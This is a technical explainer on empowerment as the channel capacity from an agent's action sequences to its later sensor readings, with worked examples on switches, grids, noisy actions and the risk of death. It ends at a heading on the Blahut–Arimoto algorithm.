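# Empowerment as Channel Capacity from an Agent's Actions to Its Later Sensor States

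## The perception-action loop and the information theory needed

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could change what it will later sense. An agent is anything that acts through an actuator (legs, wheels, a hand) and senses through a sensor, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a dot in a simulated grid. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005. They combined an existing diagram of how actions and perceptions affect each other with Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication.

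### A utility function for an agent with no particular goal

A utility function gives every situation a score, and an agent that follows it seeks situations with higher scores. Engineers usually write one for a single task and a single machine, and start again when either changes. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked in *Empowerment* whether nature has a more general method. Living organisms commonly rely on homeostasis. An animal that keeps its temperature and blood sugar within bounds always has a local hint about what to do next. The mechanism is simple and general, but evolution had to find which variables to regulate separately for each branch of life.

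Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv hypothesised that one function might serve all species. It would have to be local, so that an agent could use it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of its past, and universal, so that the same method applied to any body in any niche. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) argues that such a function would be biologically useful because selection gives sparse feedback. A single wrong action can kill, populations are often small, and an individual can try only a tiny fraction of the behaviours open to it. A score that varied between situations within an animal's lifetime could guide it wherever no specific drive had yet evolved.

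The 2005 paper offers three examples of what the score might measure, each too specific to serve on its own: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. Sugar lets the bacterium survive longer, and so gives it more places it could move to. Status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money opens up activities. The paper treats all three as proxies for how much the agent could do next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add an everyday example: most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. These examples make the hypothesis attractive but don't test it.

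The board game Othello provides a clearer test, because its games have a winner. Two players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs caught between it and another disc of the mover's colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. "Mobility" is the number of moves a player can make, and it matters more in mid-game than the number of discs. Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, describes a tournament game between the program Iago and a greedier program, The Moor. After thirty moves The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but it could no longer choose where to play. Iago forced it into one bad move after another and won 51 to 13.

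Even in Othello, though, counting legal moves is not enough, because a player with many moves, all of them bad, still has to make a bad one. Rosenbloom therefore separates acceptable moves from unacceptable ones. Much of the benefit also comes from reducing the opponent's moves. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995) evolved networks that chose moves without look-ahead and tested them against a search program that valued squares by their position. After 2,000 generations, the best networks were winning 70% of their games. In ten wins they analysed, the network had on average twice as many moves available as the search program during the middle and end game. Mobility in Othello is therefore partly a difference between two players' options, while the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues drew from it concerns only one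 agent's options.

### Places as what one can perceive and do there

The rules of a board game define the moves and their effects. Outside a game, different actions may have the same effect, and one action may have different effects on different occasions. Turning a page with the left hand may or may not count as a different action from turning it with the right. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this depends on where one observes the effect, since the page looks the same either way but the feeling in the hands differs.

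To settle such questions, they turned to the psychologist James Gibson and his book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). Gibson held that animals perceive the world in terms of what it offers them, which he called its "affordances". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the affordance depends on both the surface and the body. In *The Meaningful Environment*, Gibson similarly distinguishes a place from a point. Locating a point requires a coordinate system, but you can locate a place by the larger place that contains it, such as a fireplace in a cabin by the bend of a river. Places in a habitat afford different things, such as food, refuge or, at the brink of a cliff, a fall.

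An affordance also does not change when the observer's needs change. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson argues that a postbox affords posting letters even to someone with nothing to post, whereas earlier psychologists thought that an object's value came from the observer's need. The idea therefore suits an agent with no current goal, whose options exist whether or not it wants to use them.

Klyubin and colleagues adopted this perspective strictly, defining what an agent does solely by what it perceives. If its sensor registers only the page number, the two ways of turning the page count as the same action. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control does not count towards the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly.

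Klyubin and colleagues also added a numerical measure, using Shannon's information theory, which Gibson had rejected for perception. He wrote that "The world does not speak to the observer", so a theory of messages seemed to him the wrong theory. Klyubin and colleagues reply that others had already applied information theory to perception and action without assuming that anyone intends to communicate. The objection applies even less to their own construction, because the agent is both sender and receiver and the world is the channel.

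### The loop, unrolled in time

The model has three variables at each time step t. Sₜ is the sensor state, Aₜ is the action, and Rₜ is the state of everything else, including the environment and the parts of the agent's body that are neither sensor nor actuator. If the agent has several sensors or actuators, S and A stand for their combined states.

To draw the loop, write R₁, R₂, R₃ in a row from left to right. Under each R put the S for that moment, and beside each S put the A. Then add four kinds of arrow:

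- from Rₜ to Sₜ, because the sensor reads the world as it is now;
- from Sₜ to Aₜ, because the agent picks its action in the light of that reading;
- from Aₜ to Rₜ₊₁, because the action alters the world;
- from Rₜ to Rₜ₊₁, because the world also carries on by itself.

The same pattern repeats at every step. No arrow runs directly from an action to a later sensor state, so an action can affect a later reading only through R. For an agent at a light switch, A is the position it chooses for the switch, R includes the wiring and the lamp, and S is what its light sensor reads afterwards. This simplest version has no memory, but Salge and colleagues also draw one with an extra variable M, which carries information from past readings into later choices.

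Such a drawing is a causal Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly only on the variables whose arrows point into it, and each arrow stands for a mechanism. The causal interpretation matters because an action can predict a later sensor reading without producing it. For example, an agent might open an umbrella whenever it senses dark clouds. The open umbrella then helps predict that the next reading will be of rain, but it does not affect the weather. The clouds, which are part of R, lead to the umbrella through S and to the rain through the next R.

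To remove this kind of false credit, Klyubin and colleagues cut the arrow from S to A and choose the actions at random, independently of everything else in the system. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the body, the "empty shell" that is left. Any correlation between the actions and later sensor readings must then come from the actions' effects on the world. A table of probabilities p(s|a) describes this relationship by giving the probability of each later sensor state s for every action a. Information theorists call such a table a channel. The input a may be a single action or a sequence of actions.

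### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon's theory measures how well the output of a channel reveals its input, and it begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values x that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and an outcome that is certain has none.

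The conditional entropy of the sensor state given the action is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows A:

H(S|A) = −Σₐ p(a) Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ p(s|a).

If every action has exactly one outcome, this is zero. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty from the first quantity to the second:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

The two forms are equal, so the action reveals as much about the reading as the reading reveals about the action. Written out in full, the same quantity is

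I(A;S) = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], with p(s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s|a).

Two ingredients go into it: the channel p(s|a), which the body and the world fix, and the input distribution p(a), which says how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity removes the second by taking the best case:

C = max I(A;S), over all possible distributions p(a).

### A switch that works nine times in ten

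Take a switch with two positions and a lamp that obeys it 90% of the time. In the other 10% the lamp does the opposite. The agent's sensor reads the lamp without error, so the channel is this table:

| Agent sets the switch to | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This is the binary symmetric channel, the standard first example of a noisy channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with a disk drive that flips each bit with probability f. For the switch, f = 0.1.

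Whichever position the agent picks, the lamp is then a 90/10 gamble, so H(S|A) is the entropy of such a gamble. With H(0.1) as shorthand for it,

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

Nothing the agent does can change that term. It can change H(S), the overall uncertainty about the lamp, which is largest at 1 bit when on and off are equally likely. The agent achieves this by choosing each position half the time. The capacity is therefore

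C = 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Other habits of choosing give less, although the switch is the same:

| Share of "on" choices | Chance that the lamp is on | H(S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.412 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent always chooses "on". The mutual information is zero because the choice was never in doubt, so the lamp's state gives no information about it. The switch still works nine times in ten, and the capacity is still 0.531 bits. Capacity depends only on the channel, while mutual information also depends on how the agent uses the channel.

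One bit here means a free choice between two alternatives, where the later sensor reading fully determines which one was chosen. A perfect switch provides one bit, and k bits correspond to 2ᵏ outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart without error. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, and it can be a fraction of a bit per use. The lamp obeys the switch 90% of the time, which gives a capacity of about 0.53 bits per setting. Over a thousand settings, someone using a suitable error-correcting code could send about 530 bits to the lamp with very few mistakes. Each individual setting still has a 10% chance of failing, so 0.53 bits doesn't mean that the agent gets its way 53% of the time.

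A bit also does not measure how large or valuable a change is. A switch that floods a valley and a switch that lights a lamp have the same capacity if they are equally reliable and the agent's sensor distinguishes their two results equally well. If the lamp always turned off when the switch was set to on, and on when it was set to off, the switch would still have a capacity of one bit, because the lamp's state would reveal the agent's choice perfectly. The measure is deliberately defined without reference to meaning because it is supposed to apply to any body and any world.

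Capacity also corrects the fault in counting actions. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, contrasts an agent whose hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result, and which therefore has no control, with one that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart, and so has two futures to choose from. If the switch gains a third position that does exactly what "off" does, the number of actions rises from two to three but the capacity stays at 0.531 bits. An agent that picked the three positions equally often would get only 0.479 bits, because it would choose "off" too often. To reach the capacity, it has to treat the two "off" positions as one action and divide half of its choices between them.

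Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's possible action sequences to its later sensor state. Capacity presupposes full control over the input, so it has a direction, from what the agent does to what it later senses. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show on its own whether one variable causes another or is only a sign of it.

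## The definition, and why it counts reachable states when nothing is random

The light switch needed only one action, but most of what an agent can bring about takes several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore let the agent act for n steps and then read its sensor once. Empowerment is the most information that the whole sequence of actions can put into that one reading:

Eₙ = max I(Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁).

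The horizon, n, is the number of actions. Together, the actions Aₜ to Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ form the channel's input. The output, Sₜ₊ₙ, is the sensor state just after the last action, and I is mutual information. Salge and colleagues start the n actions at t+1 and read the sensor at t+n+1.

The definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not look at its sensor along the way. One can therefore treat each sequence as a single action. An agent with |A| actions at each step has |A|ⁿ sequences of length n.

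The maximum runs over probabilities for whole action sequences, so a later action may depend on earlier ones, which can raise the value. Suppose an agent on a line steps left or right, twice. It ends two cells to the left, two cells to the right, or back where it began. If it tosses a fair coin for each step, it returns to its starting cell half the time, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits, the most that independent choices can give. If it instead picks left-left, left-right or right-right with probability one third each, all three endings are equally likely and the mutual information is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

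### Starting from a particular state

The same sequence can have different effects in different places. State-dependent empowerment fixes the world state r from which the agent starts:

Eₙ(r) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | Rₜ = r).

The channel is now p(s|a,r), the table of probabilities for an agent that starts in r. The perception-action loop gives this table directly. Number the actions a₁ to aₙ and the world states that follow them r₁ to rₙ. Then

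p(s | a₁, …, aₙ, r) = Σ p(r₁|r,a₁) p(r₂|r₁,a₂) … p(rₙ|rₙ₋₁,aₙ) p(s|rₙ),

where the sum runs over every path r₁, …, rₙ that the world could take. Each factor but the last is one step of the world under one action, and the last is the sensor reading the final state.

Without a fixed r, the table is an average over all possible starting states, which gives a single number for the agent. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a review of such measures, points out that an agent that uses empowerment to guide its actions needs the state-dependent version, because it has to compare situations. From here on, "empowerment" means Eₙ(r) unless noted otherwise.

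### The smallest and largest possible values

Empowerment cannot be negative. It is the maximum mutual information over all distributions of action sequences, and a distribution that always picks the same sequence gives zero mutual information.

In fact no distribution gives a negative value. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2014) prove this by comparing the joint distribution p(a,s) with the product p(a)p(s), which is what the joint distribution would be if actions and readings were independent. The proof needs only the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at x = 1:

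−I(A;S) = Σ p(a,s) log₂ [p(a)p(s) / p(a,s)] ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ p(a,s) [p(a)p(s) / p(a,s) − 1] ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the products p(a)p(s) add up to at most 1 and the joint probabilities p(a,s) add up to exactly 1. Mutual information is therefore zero only when p(a,s) = p(a)p(s) for every pair, which means the reading is independent of the action sequence.

Empowerment is zero exactly when every action sequence gives the same probabilities for the later sensor state. All the rows of the channel table are then identical, so the sensor state is independent of the sequence however the agent chooses it. If two rows differ, the agent can choose between those two sequences with equal probability, which makes the mutual information positive.

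Empowerment can be zero even when the sensor reading varies. A screen of random static has many possible states, but an agent has no empowerment over it if its actions do not change the probabilities of those states. Paralysis and blindness both make the probabilities of the sensor readings the same for every action, and so does a world that undoes every change before the sensor reads it. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death by a predator as a state in which all actions have the same effect, which makes empowerment zero. Zero empowerment does not imply death, however, because a living agent also has none at a short horizon if its actions take longer than that to affect its sensor.

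The upper limits come from the two ways of writing mutual information:

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ |A|ⁿ = n log₂ |A|,

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ |S|.

In each line, the first inequality holds because conditional entropy is never negative, and the second because entropy is largest when all values are equally likely. |S| is the number of different sensor states. Empowerment is therefore at most the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of the number of sensor states, whichever is smaller. An agent with five actions has at most 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step and 11.61 bits over five. If its sensor has only two states, it has at most one bit over any number of steps.

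The limit set by the actions also holds for broader definitions of empowerment. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), the agent can react to what it observes along the way and the whole path counts as the output, but the limit is still n log₂ |A|. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that an agent reaches this limit when every action sequence leads to a different result. Usually many sequences lead to the same result, so the agent falls short of the limit.

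### Sequences with the same effect

Two sequences have the same effect if their rows in the table are identical, so that each gives every sensor state the same probability. To see what such duplicates do to empowerment, write mutual information as an average over sequences:

I(A;S) = Σₐ p(a) D(a), with D(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

If sequences a and b have identical rows, then D(a) = D(b), and together they contribute [p(a) + p(b)] D(a) to the mutual information. The overall probabilities p(s) also depend only on the total p(a) + p(b), so the mutual information stays the same however the agent divides that total between them. Replacing the pair with a single option that has their combined probability therefore does not change the maximum.

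Klyubin and colleagues call the merged options "meta-actions". If all an agent's sequences fall into two groups, it has two meta-actions and at most one bit of empowerment. It has less than one bit if both groups can produce the same reading, as they did for the switch that worked nine times in ten.

Which sequences merge depends on where the agent is. In open space, "left" and "stay" lead to different cells, but they lead to the same cell when there is a wall on the left. Sequences can merge even when one takes more effort than the other, so walking round the block and standing still can count as one option. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent need not tell equivalent actions apart unless something else, such as the effort an action takes, makes the difference matter.

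### The proof for a world without chance

When nothing is random, each action sequence of length n leads from the starting state r to exactly one sensor state. The reachable set is the set of sensor states that these sequences can produce. If it contains N states, empowerment is log₂ N.

1. Anyone who knows the sequence knows the reading. Every entry in the channel table is 0 or 1, so H(S|A) = 0.
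2. Mutual information is therefore I(A;S) = H(S) − 0 = H(S). To maximise it, the agent has to make its later reading as uncertain as possible to someone who doesn't know which sequence it chose.
3. The reading always lies in the reachable set, which has N members. Its entropy is therefore at most log₂ N.
4. The agent can attain this limit. For each reachable sensor state, pick one sequence that leads to it, and give each of these N sequences probability 1/N. All N readings are then equally likely, so H(S) = log₂ N.

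Salge and colleagues gave the argument in their review. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) spells out the choice of one sequence per state in the fourth step. Choosing all sequences equally often would not generally work, because many more sequences lead to some states than to others.

The proof needs deterministic laws, but Csaky (2026) stresses in *Prediction and Empowerment* that the starting context must also include everything else that affects the result, such as any noise still to come. If the agent might have started in either of two cells, the same walk could end in two places, and H(S|A) would not be zero even under deterministic laws.

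When the conditions hold, the agent can pick any of the N readings and get it without error on a single try, which was not possible with the faulty switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the deterministic case a "zero-error count".

### An open grid

Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is, and its sensor reports its exact position. Because the world is deterministic, empowerment can be calculated by counting the cells the agent can reach.

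The distance that matters is the number of moves between two cells, with no diagonal steps. In n steps the agent can get no further than distance n. It can also finish in any cell within that distance, by walking there directly and staying put for the remaining steps. There is one cell at distance 0, and there are 4 at distance 1, 8 at distance 2 and in general 4d at distance d. The total is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + 2n(n + 1) = 2n² + 2n + 1.

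In one step the agent can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells (log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits), and in five steps it can reach 61 (log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits). These values don't depend on where the agent starts, because the grid looks the same from every cell.

With two steps, one can check by hand how the sequences merge. The agent has 5 × 5 = 25 of them:

| Where the agent ends | Number of such cells | Sequences leading to each |
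|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 1 | 5 |
| Next to it | 4 | 2 |
| Diagonal from it | 4 | 2 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 4 | 1 |

Five sequences return the agent to its starting cell: staying twice, and going out and back in each of the four directions. If the agent chose all 25 sequences equally often, it would be five times as likely to end in its starting cell as in any cell two away in a straight line, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, the agent has to choose sequences so that all 13 final cells are equally likely.

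A program can find the same numbers by brute force. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes running every action sequence, recording the final sensor reading and counting the different readings. For five steps on this grid, that takes 5⁵ = 3,125 runs to find 61 cells. Longer sequences soon require an impractical number of runs. Earlier work had therefore estimated 15-step empowerment for an agent with twelve actions by trying a random sample of its roughly 15 quadrillion sequences. In a deterministic world, sampling may underestimate empowerment by missing some reachable states, but it never overestimates it, because every state it finds is reachable.

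When there are few world states, a program can save work by merging action sequences that lead to the same state. It keeps a list of the world states reachable so far and tries each action once from each of them, instead of following every sequence to its end. On the open grid, this takes 425 single moves for five steps. The program has to merge by world state at this stage, not by sensor reading, because two situations that look the same to the agent may develop differently later.

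### The same grid without "stay"

If the agent has to move at every step, it reaches fewer cells. Each move changes the sum of its x and y coordinates by 1, up or down, so the sum alternates between even and odd, and the agent alternates between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. After one step it can be in any of the four neighbouring cells but not in the one it left.

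To count the cells, take the starting cell as the origin and follow two numbers, u = x + y and v = x − y. Each of the four moves changes both by 1:

| Move | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| Left | −1 | −1 |
| Up | +1 | −1 |
| Down | −1 | +1 |

All four combinations of signs occur, so the agent can steer u and v independently. After n moves, u can have any of the n + 1 values −n, −n + 2, …, n, and so can v. Each pair of values belongs to a different cell, so the agent can reach (n + 1)² cells. Po-Shen Loh's *2006 AMC 12B Problem 18*, a worked solution to a math competition question about ten-step paths, also gives 121 = 11² endpoints.

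| Steps | Cells with "stay" | Empowerment | Cells without "stay" | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 36 | 5.17 bits |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 bits | 121 | 6.92 bits |

Allowing the agent to do nothing adds n² reachable cells, since 2n² + 2n + 1 − (n + 1)² = n². At long horizons, this nearly doubles the count and so adds nearly one bit of empowerment.

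The difference arises because the definition uses only the sensor reading after exactly n actions, so cells that the agent passes through on the way do not count. Klyubin and colleagues also allow other outputs, such as the whole series of readings from the first step to the last. On the open grid, the series of positions would reveal every action, so all 3,125 five-step sequences would count as different, even those that end in the same cell, and five-step empowerment would rise from 5.93 to 11.61 bits.

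### Why it is not a count of actions or of world states

Of the two agents that Klyubin and colleagues contrasted, the one whose hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the one with two reliable, distinguishable results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Counting actions instead would give the first agent log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and the second only 1 bit if it had just two actions.

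The second agent has one bit of empowerment however its actions divide between the two results. Suppose it has a hundred actions, and 99 turn a lamp off while one turns it on. Choosing at random among all hundred would yield only 0.08 bits, because the lamp would almost always be off. But empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, and the agent reaches that maximum by choosing the "on" action half the time. Empowerment therefore counts a result in full even if only one action in a hundred produces it, and it does not measure how hard that action would be to find.

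Counting actions is enough to compute empowerment when every action has a distinct result. In Othello, different legal moves always leave different boards. If a player reads the whole board immediately after moving, one-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of mobility, the number of legal moves. Klyubin and colleagues present empowerment as a generalised form of mobility.

The list of actions is partly a matter of description. Programmers commonly give a grid agent the same actions everywhere and leave it in place if it walks into a wall. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) follows this convention and notes that one could instead remove blocked moves from the list and get similar predictions. For the agent with five actions, the two descriptions agree exactly. In a corner, its two blocked moves have the same result as "stay", which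 leaves three results, or 1.58 bits, and removing those moves leaves the same three. If the agent has no "stay" action, walking into a wall is the only way to remain in place, so in a corner it has three results if it may try blocked moves and only two if it may not.

Empowerment depends on how many different sensor readings the agent can produce after n steps, not on how many states the world has. The open grid has infinitely many cells, but the agent can reach only 61 of them in five steps. If the sensor reported only the column, those 61 cells would yield 11 readings, and empowerment would fall from 5.93 to 3.46 bits, although the agent could still reach the same cells.

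The literature's wording can hide this difference. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* uses "reachable states" as shorthand for reachable sensor states. Ji and colleagues use S for the world state because their agent observes everything. With a perfect sensor, the number of reachable readings equals the number of reachable world states. With any other deterministic sensor, the number of readings can be smaller but never larger, since one world state cannot produce two different readings.

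## Empowerment when actions have uncertain results

When chance affects what an action does, the number of reachable sensor states can overstate an agent's control. The lamp that responds wrongly to its switch one time in ten has two reachable states, so counting them gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but the capacity is only 0.531 bits. If the lamp responded wrongly half the time, both states would still be reachable, but empowerment would be zero because the lamp would be on or off with equal chance whatever the agent did.

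Counting reachable outcomes can greatly overstate empowerment in a noisy world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random channels, each with eight actions and five outcomes, in which practically any action could lead to any outcome. Counting would give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for every channel, but the average capacity was 0.585 bits.

### Varied outcomes that the action predicts

The formula for mutual information shows what the count leaves out:

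I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

In a deterministic world H(S|A) is zero, so empowerment depends only on the variety of the readings, H(S). With noise, empowerment is high only if the readings are both varied and predictable from the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can meet both conditions without travelling far if it can switch between many states within a small area.

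Suppose an agent has one button that always turns a lamp on and another that always turns it off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. A third button that sets the lamp on or off at random adds nothing, because the first two can make the lamp's state as uncertain as possible, and pressing the third only makes that state harder to predict from the button pressed. The agent reaches the channel capacity only if it never presses the third button.

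Now suppose the third button instead lights one of a hundred coloured lamps at random, and no other button lights any of them. The agent can't choose the colour, but any coloured light shows that it pressed the third button. It can reach 102 readings but can tell apart only three options, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A random action therefore adds at most one option, and it adds less when its results overlap with those of other actions.

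Whether an action a is worth using depends on how far its results differ from the agent's overall mix of results, as measured by D(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) states that a set of weights p(a) achieves the capacity C exactly when D(a) = C for every action with a positive weight and D(a) ≤ C for every action with zero weight.

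These examples have three actions and three sensor readings. The first action gives the first reading 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The second action does the same for the second reading. These two actions alone have a capacity of 0.447 bits. Adding a third action that gives the third reading half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time raises the capacity only to 0.466 bits, which is reached when the agent chooses that action 13.8% of the time. If the third action instead gives the third reading 30% of the time and each of the others 35%, the capacity is reached by never choosing it. It still makes the third reading three times as likely as either other action does, but its result is too unpredictable for this to increase the capacity.

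Ji and colleagues interpret this geometrically, for agents that choose among reactive policies instead of fixed action sequences. They treat each policy's probability distribution over future states as a point, and D as a kind of distance. Empowerment is then the radius of the region of reachable distributions. A policy whose distribution lies well inside the region does not increase the radius, even if it could lead to many different states.

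### One reliable action and one noisy one

The smallest interesting case has two actions and two sensor states. One action always gives s₁, and the other gives s₁ or s₂ with equal chance:

| Action | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let w be the share of the time that the agent uses the noisy action. It then senses s₂ with probability w/2, so H(S) = H(w/2), where H(x) again stands for the entropy of a gamble with probabilities x and 1 − x. The reliable action leaves no uncertainty about the result and the noisy one leaves 1 bit, so H(S|A) = w. The mutual information is

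I(w) = H(w/2) − w.

The slope of H(x) is log₂ [(1 − x)/x], and the mutual information is largest where its own slope is zero:

½ log₂ [(1 − w/2) / (w/2)] − 1 = 0.

The ratio in brackets must therefore be 4, which makes w/2 = 1/5 and w = 0.4. The capacity is

C = H(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits = log₂ (5/4).

The condition for the best weights confirms this. With w = 0.4, the overall probabilities are 0.8 for s₁ and 0.2 for s₂, and D is 0.322 bits for both actions:

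- Reliable: log₂ (1/0.8) = 0.322.
- Noisy: ½ log₂ (0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.2) = −0.339 + 0.661 = 0.322.

The noisy action gets less than half the weight because each use adds one bit of unpredictability. It still gets some weight because without it the agent would have only one possible result and zero empowerment.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. Here that number is 5/4, although two states are reachable. The noisy action produces s₂ half the time, but it adds only a quarter of an effective state because otherwise it has the same result as the reliable action.

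### Options that carry a risk of death

A failure reduces empowerment less when the agent can recognise it as a failure. Suppose an agent has k actions, each of which kills it with probability q and otherwise leads to its own distinct outcome. "Dead" counts as one more sensor state, the same for every action.

Someone who knows the action is uncertain only about whether the agent survives, so H(S|A) = H(q). Someone who doesn't know the action is also uncertain, if the agent survives, about which action it took, so H(S) = H(q) + (1 − q)H(A). Subtracting gives

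I(A;S) = (1 − q)H(A),

which is largest when the agent uses all k actions equally often:

C = (1 − q) log₂ k.

With two options and a 10% risk, this is 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get the same figure for an interface that delivers the chosen result 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that doesn't depend on the choice. The faulty lamp switch also works 90% of the time but has a capacity of only 0.531 bits, because each of its failures looks like a success of the opposite setting.

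With 16 options and a 25% risk of death, the capacity is 0.75 × 4 = 3 bits. Eight options with no risk of death also give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the two situations have equal empowerment.

This is correct as a statement about information, since the reading carries the full 4 bits about the agent's choice three times out of four and none the rest of the time. But it is hard to defend as a guide to which situation is better, because the same formula gives two safe options the same value as four options with a 50% chance of death. The value also stays the same if the failure is harmless, as when a button sometimes does nothing and the agent notices. Capacity is also a rate over many independent uses of a channel, and an agent that dies at the first use cannot make the others.

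Klyubin and colleagues remarked in 2005 that death makes all actions equivalent and so leaves no empowerment. Salge and colleagues conclude that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) include this kind of death in a simulated world where an agent has to find food. When its energy reaches zero, the agent can no longer move, whatever it tries.

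One-step empowerment does not include this later loss, because it ends with the reading that shows the death, but empowerment over a longer horizon can. Suppose the agent faces the same 25% risk at every step, and each sequence of actions leads to a different outcome if the agent survives. Over two steps it has 16² = 256 possible outcomes, or 8 bits, but it survives only 56.25% of the time, so its empowerment is 0.5625 × 8 = 4.5 bits. An agent with eight safe options per step has 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. Over five steps, the risky agent's empowerment is 4.7 bits and the safe agent's is 15 bits.

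If the agent runs the risk only once, however, a longer horizon doesn't help. Suppose it faces the 25% risk on the first step and afterwards has 16 safe options at every step. Its empowerment over n steps is 0.75 × 4n = 3n bits, the same as with eight safe options per step, for any n.

Death can raise empowerment when the agent can choose it. If an agent with eight safe options gains a ninth that always kills it, it has nine distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment rises from 3 to 3.17 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives a small example of the same effect over several steps. An agent has two actions in a world of three states, one of which is a dead state it can never leave. From one of the living states, most of the 32 five-step action sequences end in death, but empowerment stays at 1 bit because the agent can still choose between death and one other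 distinct outcome.

A different measure of power might treat risk more sensibly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, score how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. In the simplest case, C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g when trying to, and power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and a larger value gives more weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham argue that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. They favour ζ = 2.

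If each outcome in which the agent survives counts as one goal, the 16 risky options score log₂ (16 × 0.75²) = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The eight safe options score 3 bits, so the risky set ranks slightly higher. Only an exponent above about 2.4 reverses the order. Heitzig and Potham also discuss a modified capacity that subtracts a further (ζ − 1)H(S|A) from the mutual information. With ζ = 2, the risky options score at most 3 − 0.811 = 2.19 bits and the safe ones still score 3. Deciding how many extra options make up for a risk of death requires a judgement about how much reliability and survival are worth, which information theory alone does not provide. Heitzig and Potham make this judgement explicit through the exponent and through separate rules for combining power over time.

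### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

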